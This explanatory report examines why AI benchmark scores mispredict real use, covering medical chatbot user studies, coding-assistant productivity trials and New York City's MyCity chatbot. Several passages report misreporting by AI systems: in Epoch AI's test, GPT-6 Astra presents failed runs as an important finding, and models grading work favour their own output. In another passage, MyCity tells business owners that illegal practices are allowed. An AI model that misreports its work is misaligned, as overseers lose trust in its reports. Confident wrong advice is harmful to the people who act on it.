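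People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better. Its odds of naming one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts an upper limit on its score:

Chatbot users' odds = 34.5 / 65.5 ≈ 0.53, at most

Control group's odds = 1.76 × 0.53 ≈ 0.93, at most

Control group's share = 0.93 / 1.93 ≈ 48%, at most

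The chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group. The four groups together were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Bean and colleagues write on their lab's website that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. Their claim is fair for identifying conditions but too strong for choosing a course of action, which arguably matters more to someone deciding whether to go to hospital.

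### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition at least 90% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 66% to 73% of the time when talking to users. To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Doctors interview patients because a patient may not know which symptom is important.

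Users were also barely able to tell the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users' final answers named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than the roughly 34% expected from picking at random among the suggestions.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended calling part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Some users had little basis for spotting such errors, and one explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

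### Why simulated users did not predict the result

Recruiting people takes time, so researchers often have one language model play the patient while another gives advice. The Oxford team repeated its experiment this way. It gave GPT-4o each scenario and both questions, and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge. This simulated patient consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, for 300 conversations.

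The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the human users' rates. A developer could correct for these inflated scores if they at least showed which scenarios people find hard. To check whether they did, the researchers fitted a line relating human scores to simulated scores across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than another, people did too. The slopes for the course of action were between 0.20 and 0.33, with wide margins of error. The slopes for conditions were between −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship.

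The simulated patients also varied far less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. This is probably because GPT-4o could refer to the full scenario, wrote clearly and kept its medical knowledge despite being told to have none. It was therefore less likely than a person to omit the crucial symptom or misread the reply.

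The models' scores on exam questions were also a poor predictor of how well users did with them. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

Newer simulators try to imitate ordinary users more closely. *MTDiag* (2026), a set of diagnostic conversations, simulates patients with a model trained on what people typed to ChatGPT, so that they are vague and leave things out. The simulator in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) varies how much a user reveals in the first message, based on notes on 10,965 real conversations. Both changes address the incomplete opening messages in the Oxford transcripts, but they do less about the second loss, when a user has the right answer on screen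 and picks another. Anyone who wants to rely on such a simulator can compare it with real people on the same scenarios, as the Oxford team did.

### An assistant for clinicians in Kenya

Trained users might lose less of a chatbot's performance than untrained ones. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at key points in the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer makes every decision.

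From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 study visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know about the tool, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits on a five-point scale. The two lowest ratings counted as errors.

In the main study period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the panel found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

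At first the tool did much less: in February it reduced treatment errors by only 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians were leaving many red warnings unresolved. Penda's staff watched them work and found that the warnings often arrived too late because the software slowed down when many people used it. Penda fixed the delay, adjusted the instructions to the model, appointed coaches and showed each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red warning then fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at 40% among clinicians who could not see the warnings. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so a test of the model alone would not have shown the improvement.

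The panel judged notes rather than patients, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better records rather than better care. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

The study could not show that the AI improved patients' recovery. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, the study was too small to detect a difference of that size, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. How patients felt was also an unreliable guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those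 who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

### The randomised trial that followed

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested how a near-identical tool affected patient outcomes. The study was published in June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Its main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered patients who came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing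 which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool and the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic, for instance, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the other.

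The trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failure, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They later estimated that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose possible heart defect would have gone unnoticed without the tool. A few such cases would barely change the overall failure rate, because 98% of patients avoid treatment failure anyway.

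Agweyu and colleagues did confirm that the tool improved clinicians' notes. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each.

The trial also found that, as in Oxford, some of the value of the tool's advice was lost when people used it. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason clinicians seldom followed its advice fully.

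### Consumer chatbots in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A few weeks later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well it handled triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether relatives played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. In each response, the chatbot had to pick one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

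ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, the result that drew the most attention. This figure comes from only four case descriptions covering two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In an additional test on textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses.

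A problem with a safety feature, a crisis-line banner, is harder to dismiss. In one case, about a patient who had thought about taking an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the emergency result came from the test itself, which required models to answer with a letter and didn't let them ask questions. They ran the same 60 cases on six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the message and the form of the answer.

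| Message and answer | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's own style, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own style, letter | 84.4% | 21% |

All the answers counted in the 50% told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale had no same-day option, so the scoring placed them under "within 24–48 hours". In 60% of the free-text answers, the chatbot also told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something it asked them to check or report. The test stopped after one message, so it could not show what would have happened next.

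The two teams disagree about how real users would affect a chatbot's performance. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the chatbot would do worse with real users than it did in their test, because people leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask a real patient follow-up questions. Neither team tested the chatbots with patients, so neither can settle the disagreement.

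Other researchers have tested newer chatbots with people. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors who watched every conversation never had to stop one for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to up to six of them. The researchers did not compare the chatbot with anything else, and Google's parent company paid for the study. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a larger experiment, offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health App. People who used a chatbot designed to prepare them for a medical appointment were more likely to feel ready for it than those who used an ordinary chatbot. The study had no group without a chatbot.

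It is therefore unclear whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed. The models have probably improved when tested alone. The Oxford models chose the right course of action 56% of the time, whereas the six newer models were in the accepted range about 80% of the time. But the cases were different, and either of two answers was accepted in 24 of the 60 newer cases. An earlier comparison on a single set of cases, *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, found no overall improvement across 16 ChatGPT models, the best of which scored 78%. None of these tests scores the decisions of people with a current chatbot against those of people without one, which would answer the question.

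### Objections to the evidence

The models in the Oxford study were already dated when it appeared in February 2026. Their age matters most for the results on choosing a course of action, because the models alone were wrong nearly half the time and a better model could give users better advice. It matters less for naming conditions. The models alone already scored about 95%, and most of that accuracy was lost in conversations with users, so extra medical knowledge would add little. A newer model would have to ask better questions or make its main conclusion harder to overlook. Newer models may well do so, but Bean and colleagues regard this as an open question.

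Another objection is that the participants weren't ill. They were paid a small fee to read about symptoms and may have taken less care than someone in pain, though someone in pain might be too frightened to describe symptoms well. The control group read the same scenarios for the same fee and still named more relevant conditions, so the artificial setting does not easily explain the difference between the groups. But it could have exaggerated the difference if unmotivated people find a quick search easier than a conversation.

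Some of the more favourable results are weaker evidence because developers were involved in the studies. OpenAI paid for the first Penda study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Random assignment limited OpenAI's influence, as did keeping the raters unaware of the tool. The later trial is a better check because the Gates Foundation paid for it and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. However, OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. The later trial also found better diagnoses and treatment plans, so OpenAI's involvement probably does not explain the earlier result.

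Penda may be unusual because it is a private urban network with regular audits and good digital records. Clinics with lower standards might gain more from the tool, or they might lack the staff to make it work.

### Putting people in the test

A test has to include the people who are part of the system. For a medical chatbot, that means recording whether the user supplied the necessary facts, whether the chatbot gave the right advice and what the user then decided. A failure at each point needs a different fix. If users leave out symptoms, the chatbot should ask more questions. If they receive the right advice and ignore it, a more knowledgeable model won't help much, but a shorter and clearer answer might.

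The test also needs a control group that uses whatever people would use without the chatbot. Without that comparison, a developer could present the Oxford users' 43% as twice the score of random guessing, and a critic could present it as proof that chatbots mislead people. The control group did about equally well with a search engine.

Testing chatbots with people need not be expensive. The Oxford team paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the researchers' and doctors' time. Bean and colleagues recommend starting with written scenarios, which put nobody at risk, and moving to more realistic conditions once a chatbot succeeds. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, also treats real-world triage as the decisive test and advises patients not to rely on public chatbots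 for it yet.

Tests with real patients can also be large. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a field experiment covering 179 doctors and 17,676 completed visits in about a month. The researchers randomly gave some patients access to a medical chatbot and compared what the doctors then prescribed. A third of the doctors saw no patients with access, so the researchers could check whether seeing such patients changed how doctors treated their other patients.

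Surveying users takes less work than measuring what they do, but it can't replace those measurements. All the clinicians with AI Consult who answered Penda's survey said the tool had improved the care they gave, and 75% called the improvement substantial. The trial that followed found no significant change in how often treatment failed.

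## Coding assistants: benchmark scores, users' impressions and measured results

A coding assistant writes or changes software at a programmer's request. It should be easier to evaluate than a medical chatbot because a tester can run the program to see whether it works, and coding benchmarks do this automatically. But a working program may still be insecure or hard to maintain, and the programmer may have spent longer correcting the assistant than it would have taken to write the code alone. Most benchmarks don't measure any of these problems, and programmers have misjudged whether assistants save them time.

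### What a coding benchmark checks

A typical coding benchmark gives a model a set of tasks, such as writing a function or fixing a bug in an existing project. Each task comes with automatic tests, and the model solves it if its code passes all of them. Many benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of passing, then:

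pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts at a problem has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts, a measure called pass@5. A programmer who uses the first answer gets working code only 30% of the time, so a buyer needs to know how many attempts an advertised score allows.

Some benchmarks use tasks that resemble a particular kind of work. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) test models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, and report cost and time as well as success rate.

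| | Runs solved, out of 63 | Cost of all runs | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | 9.7 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | 6.8 minutes |

The top two models have the same success rate, but Opus 5 costs 60% more and takes nearly twice as long.

A software team also needs qualities that automatic tests rarely check, such as security. Suppose an assistant writes a search page that pastes whatever the user types straight into a database command. The page finds the right customer in every test, but an attacker can type a command into the search box and delete the records. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, cite research that found security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of the solutions from systems with high pass@k scores. That figure comes from early versions of GitHub Copilot, so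 it is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes, but tests that check only for the right output would still miss them.

Other requirements are harder to check automatically. Colleagues must be able to understand the code and change it later, which may require documentation, further tests and a style that matches the rest of the project. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, can reject working code that lacks any of these.

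### METR's 2025 trial

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit, measured how much time AI tools saved developers in their ordinary work. Fortune reports that it enlisted 16 software engineers. All were experienced contributors to open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. One participant writes on domenic.me that they worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser in JavaScript.

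The developers completed 246 tasks from February to June 2025. They described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. They recorded how long each task took. Because the assignment was random, the tasks that allowed AI and those that didn't should have been about equally hard on average.

According to the abstract of METR's paper, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed that it had reduced it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these figures mean:

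| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes (plausible range 102 to 139) |

The developers could easily misjudge this because they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

An assistant can waste time even if much of its code is good. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Instructing the assistant takes 10 minutes, checking its work takes 15, and repairing bad code takes another 50. The average task then takes 50 minutes if half of the results need repair, but 65 minutes if 80% do. A modest improvement in the model can therefore be enough for an assistant that wasted time to start saving it.

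METR's trial had only 16 participants, though Fortune presented it as a challenge to the belief that AI makes workplaces more efficient. Most of the participants presumably knew their projects well enough to need little help, and a newcomer to the same code might have gained more. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* is also limited, as its title indicates, to tools that developers have since replaced, so the slowdown is now a historical result. The developers' misjudgement matters more in the long term, because better tools do not make it easier to know how long a task would have taken without them.

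### Why the 2026 follow-up gave no clear answer

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. By then, many developers had begun using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task instead of just suggesting lines of code.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Plausible range |
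|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer ranges include no change, so the measurements alone do not show that AI saved time. METR nevertheless thinks developers were probably working faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. It considers the measurements a poor guide to the size of the gain, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

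More developers than before were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, so METR's study lost some of those who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove others away. Those who stayed could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

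For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 25 of the 100 hours, or 25%. If the developer withholds two of the tasks where AI helps from the experiment, the measured saving falls to 15 of 80 hours, or 19%. If the developer withholds all five, the measured saving is zero.

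Once work had started, some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had forbidden AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Time was also hard to record because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some said that the quality of the code, documentation or tests differed depending on whether they had used AI, so the two groups of tasks did not always produce equivalent work.

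Time saved can also exaggerate the value of a tool. METR notes that agents changed which tasks developers attempted. For example, a developer might spend an hour using an agent to build a minor feature that would have taken ten hours by hand. If nobody would have spent ten hours on it, the agent has not saved nine hours of useful work.

The developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, especially since they were refusing paid work on tasks they had chosen. But they might also prefer AI because it makes the work less tedious. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The Next Web argues that dependence on AI has grown faster than the evidence that it helps, because code arrives faster but bugs and maintenance costs appear later. METR's timings could not resolve this because they covered only the work needed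 to complete a task, not the months afterwards.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Giving a model the actual work is a more direct test of whether it can do a job. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, first tried this in February 2026. Its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his own regular tasks, and the agents failed all of them.

Epoch expanded the test in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks went beyond programming, although several depended on it. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, about the same background information as a new employee, and one attempt without human help.

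In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff graded the models' work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. At 65%, Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

The missing 35% can include the part that matters most. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. The code ran and produced data, but GPT-6 Astra wrongly reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. In general, the models did better at well-defined work such as coding and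 data analysis than at work requiring judgement.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round of tests in November. The two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On tasks from Epoch's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so a company that has a model grade its own output may get inflated grades.

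GPT-6 Astra had also scored 65% in October. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model scored higher on the index but did no better at Epoch's work, while Anthropic's newer model improved at both.

The finding that no model met the standard on any task partly reflects the test's design. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and Epoch now partly automates it. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will always consist of tasks that models can't yet do. Epoch also tested whether models could replace an employee, whereas most coding assistants work with a programmer who can correct them. Work that scores 82% may be very useful to that programmer, depending on how long the remaining faults take to find and fix. The tasks also come from a single organisation with its own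 standards, so another employer could get quite different results.

Experienced users have been more enthusiastic. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Mollick asked it for something impressive to show readers and got a video that seemed to match the work of a human expert. This is consistent with Epoch's results, because a request for something impressive can be met with whatever the model does well, while an employer needs a specific piece of work done to a fixed standard. Mollick also found important gaps, and thinks they have become harder to describe now that simple errors are no longer the main problem.

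### How a benchmark score can mislead

Mondal and Bhardwaj examined 28 cases from education, health care, software and law and identified three causes of the "evaluation gap", the *International AI Safety Report*'s term for the gap between benchmark results and real use.

Proxy displacement means measuring something convenient in place of what testers care about, such as using a pass rate to judge the quality of software. This is a failure of construct validity. Temporal collapse means treating performance at one moment, often with the AI's help, as a lasting ability. For instance, a student may finish programming exercises faster with an assistant but learn less from them. Distributional concealment means that an average hides people or settings for which the system works badly. For example, an assistant could save junior engineers an hour a day while senior engineers spend an extra hour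 reviewing the results.

Their remedy is to measure what happens to people's abilities:

Utility = capability after using the system − capability before

The baseline can be a person's ability before they first used the system or their current ability without it. Suppose an engineer can find six out of ten planted bugs before the company buys an assistant. A year later, the engineer finds eight with the assistant and five without it. The assistant helps the engineer find three more bugs (8 − 5), but the engineer's unaided score has fallen by one (from 6 to 5). A pass rate for the assistant would not measure either of these effects.

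Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate the approach with an imaginary company deciding whether to give an assistant called DevAssist to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports an 89% pass rate and 32% faster completion of work requests, which would usually be enough for a purchase. Mondal and Bhardwaj want the company to consider five groups separately: senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who use the finished software. The example shows what a company should ask, but because it is invented, it can't show whether the answers would change the decision or justify the cost of getting them. Mondal and Bhardwaj also use the 28 cases only to illustrate how benchmarks mislead, so the cases don't show how often a high score is followed by a good result.

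Scores also become less informative as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express how well a benchmark task distinguishes between leading models as:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the task and c is the ability of the leading models. The function φ is highest when θ = c, because a task that all or none of the models can solve does not distinguish between them. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and rises if the task has leaked into the models' training data or if developers have tuned their models to that kind of question. A fully exposed task (z = 1) gives testers no information.

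Suppose two models both solve the 90 easy tasks in a benchmark of 100, but one solves eight of the ten hard tasks and the other solves four. Their scores, 98 and 94, look close, but a team whose work resembles the hard tasks would find the first model twice as successful as the second. Esposito and Zhang argue that writing new hard tasks takes scarce experts, but they rely on data from micro1, a vendor in that market. Their point that easy tasks can hide differences between models does not depend on those data.

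### Whether higher scores still mean more useful systems

The opposing view is that benchmarks are imperfect but higher scores still tend to indicate more useful systems. Esposito and Zhang themselves do not consider scores useless. In a summary reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch predicted in February 2026 that progress on benchmarks of economically valuable work would go along with economic usefulness. However, they thought the tasks were too self-contained to indicate full automation.

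AI systems are far more capable than they were in 2025, in practical work as well as on benchmarks. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects, including architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators judge whether each AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced with two newer versions, reached 15.8%. Some of the increase comes from better software around the models, but buyers get that improvement too. Results on Epoch's tests rose from failure on every task in February to an average of about 82% for the best model in November, although the tasks changed. METR's follow-up, though flawed, also suggests improvement.

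These comparisons are mostly between older and newer models, and newer ones tend to be better at almost everything. Buyers usually choose between models released within a few months of each other, whose scores differ much less, and an overall score has been a poor guide to that choice. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index but only matched it on Epoch's work. The next versions of both tied on the index but finished 17 points apart on the work.

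Scores for specific subjects may help. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as law, chip design and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A software company that bought the top model on either ranking would have passed over one that was better at software engineering.

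It therefore makes sense to use benchmarks to draw up a shortlist and then test the candidates on the job. A higher score also doesn't show whether a model is good enough. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks from Epoch's own work but didn't meet the full standard on any of them.

### Testing an assistant within a team

METR is considering several ways around the problems in its follow-up, all with drawbacks. Researchers could give developers fixed tasks. This would stop developers from withholding the tasks where AI helps most, but the work would be less like what they normally do. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, much as Penda Health did with its clinicians. That would prevent developers from picking tasks, but AI enthusiasts would be even less willing to join, and the study would need more people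 to detect the same effect. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to accept the rules.

An employer has some advantages over an outside researcher in measuring the effects of a coding assistant. It can choose tasks from the team's backlog before anyone knows which ones will allow AI, including tasks that developers would rather not do without AI. It can also count the time colleagues spend on review and check after six months which changes caused faults. METR had to rely on volunteers, who could leave the study or withhold tasks from it.

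## A city's chatbot for business owners, and how it could have been tested

In autumn 2023, New York City put the MyCity chatbot on its website to answer business owners' questions. Unlike programmers testing a coding assistant for their employer, who will notice if a program doesn't run, many members of the public who use a city's chatbot ask because they don't know the law, so they can't recognise a wrong answer. In *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the New York City Mayor's Office promised business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages and articles. The topics included how to comply with regulations and avoid fines, so the chatbot's stated purpose covered questions about what the law allows.

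The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) led the chatbot's development and then ran it. According to Government Technology's *NYC Releases AI Action Plan, Business-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023), the interface came from Microsoft and the model from OpenAI. The Department of Small Business Services supplied the information and worked on the tool with a contractor, Nuvalence. OpenAI was therefore the model's developer, but the city was both a developer and the deployer of the system.

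OTI tried to prevent misinformation by restricting the chatbot to the department's own material. Such chatbots usually search a set of documents for passages relevant to the question and pass them to the model, which writes the answer. The answer can be wrong even if every document is right, because the search may return the wrong page or the model may add something the page doesn't support.

### Wrong answers about the law

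Five months after the launch, reporters from The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, asked the chatbot questions typical of business owners. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of their March 2024 article, describes the results. The chatbot replied that employers could take workers' tips, that restaurants could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York City, with a minor exception on vouchers for small buildings where the landlord or their family lives. Rosalind Black of Legal Services NYC, a legal aid nonprofit, then tried the chatbot, which told her that landlords could lock tenants out and charge any rent they liked.

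The answers also varied. One reporter once got the correct answer about vouchers, but ten of the outlet's staff asked the same question and all got the wrong answer. Days later, Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported more wrong answers, including that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten.

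The reporters were looking for mistakes, so their findings don't show how often the chatbot was wrong. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, told the City Council that OTI had checked every time anyone had asked the questions in the press reports and had found few other errors. He gave no figures in that exchange, which appears in citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024). But ten wrong answers out of ten to an ordinary question from a landlord is a serious fault, whatever the chatbot's overall error rate.

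Better answers were possible with the technology of the time. Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia University, built a similar chatbot as a demonstration and got correct answers to some of the same questions, though a few correct answers are little evidence of reliability. In an interview republished by Nieman Lab, Soma said he suspected that the city had never properly loaded its documents, but he was guessing from outside. He also thought it was easy to make such a chatbot answer correctly most of the time, but almost impossible to make it do so every time.

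Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and argued that finding faults in public use is how new technology develops. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that the city strengthened the page's warning to tell visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When the reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. The warning also conflicted with the chatbot's stated purpose, because business owners have to rely on its answers if they use it to comply with regulations. In the summer of 2024, OTI replaced the original model, GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 and tightened the controls that made the chatbot decline off-topic questions.

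### What the city had tested before launch

Little is known about the tests that OTI ran before the launch. At a hearing in September 2024, a council member asked Fraser whether there had been any. Fraser replied that OTI had done a "substantial amount" of testing in-house and "sentiment testing", in which members of the public tried the chatbot and gave their opinions of its look and feel. When the council member asked about the results, Fraser mentioned positive feedback and business owners' testimonials but gave no measure of accuracy, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024).

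A month later, another council member asked how OTI had tested the chatbot's accuracy before launch. Alex Foard, who answered for OTI but was not in charge of the chatbot, had to refer the question to colleagues. He added that the "direct business owners" of a tool should judge whether it does what they need (citymeetings.nyc, *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy*, 2024). Auditors later asked for evidence, and the only record of the 2023 test they describe receiving was a one-page summary with too little detail to show whether OTI had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

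OTI may have tested more than it documented. But the city launched the chatbot the same day it announced a plan to develop a framework for evaluating AI tools, so it can't have used that framework to decide whether the chatbot was ready.

### The audit and the end of the chatbot

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published in December, covers the whole MyCity website, on which OTI had spent more than $100 million. It disputes OTI's claim that the chatbot was 95% to 99% accurate. OTI had based its percentage on the number of prompts recorded rather than the number of questions asked. Using all the questions, the auditors got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, the log records 900 of them and staff judge 870 of the answers accurate. The accuracy rate is about 97% if staff divide by the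 recorded questions, but 87% if they divide by all the questions asked.

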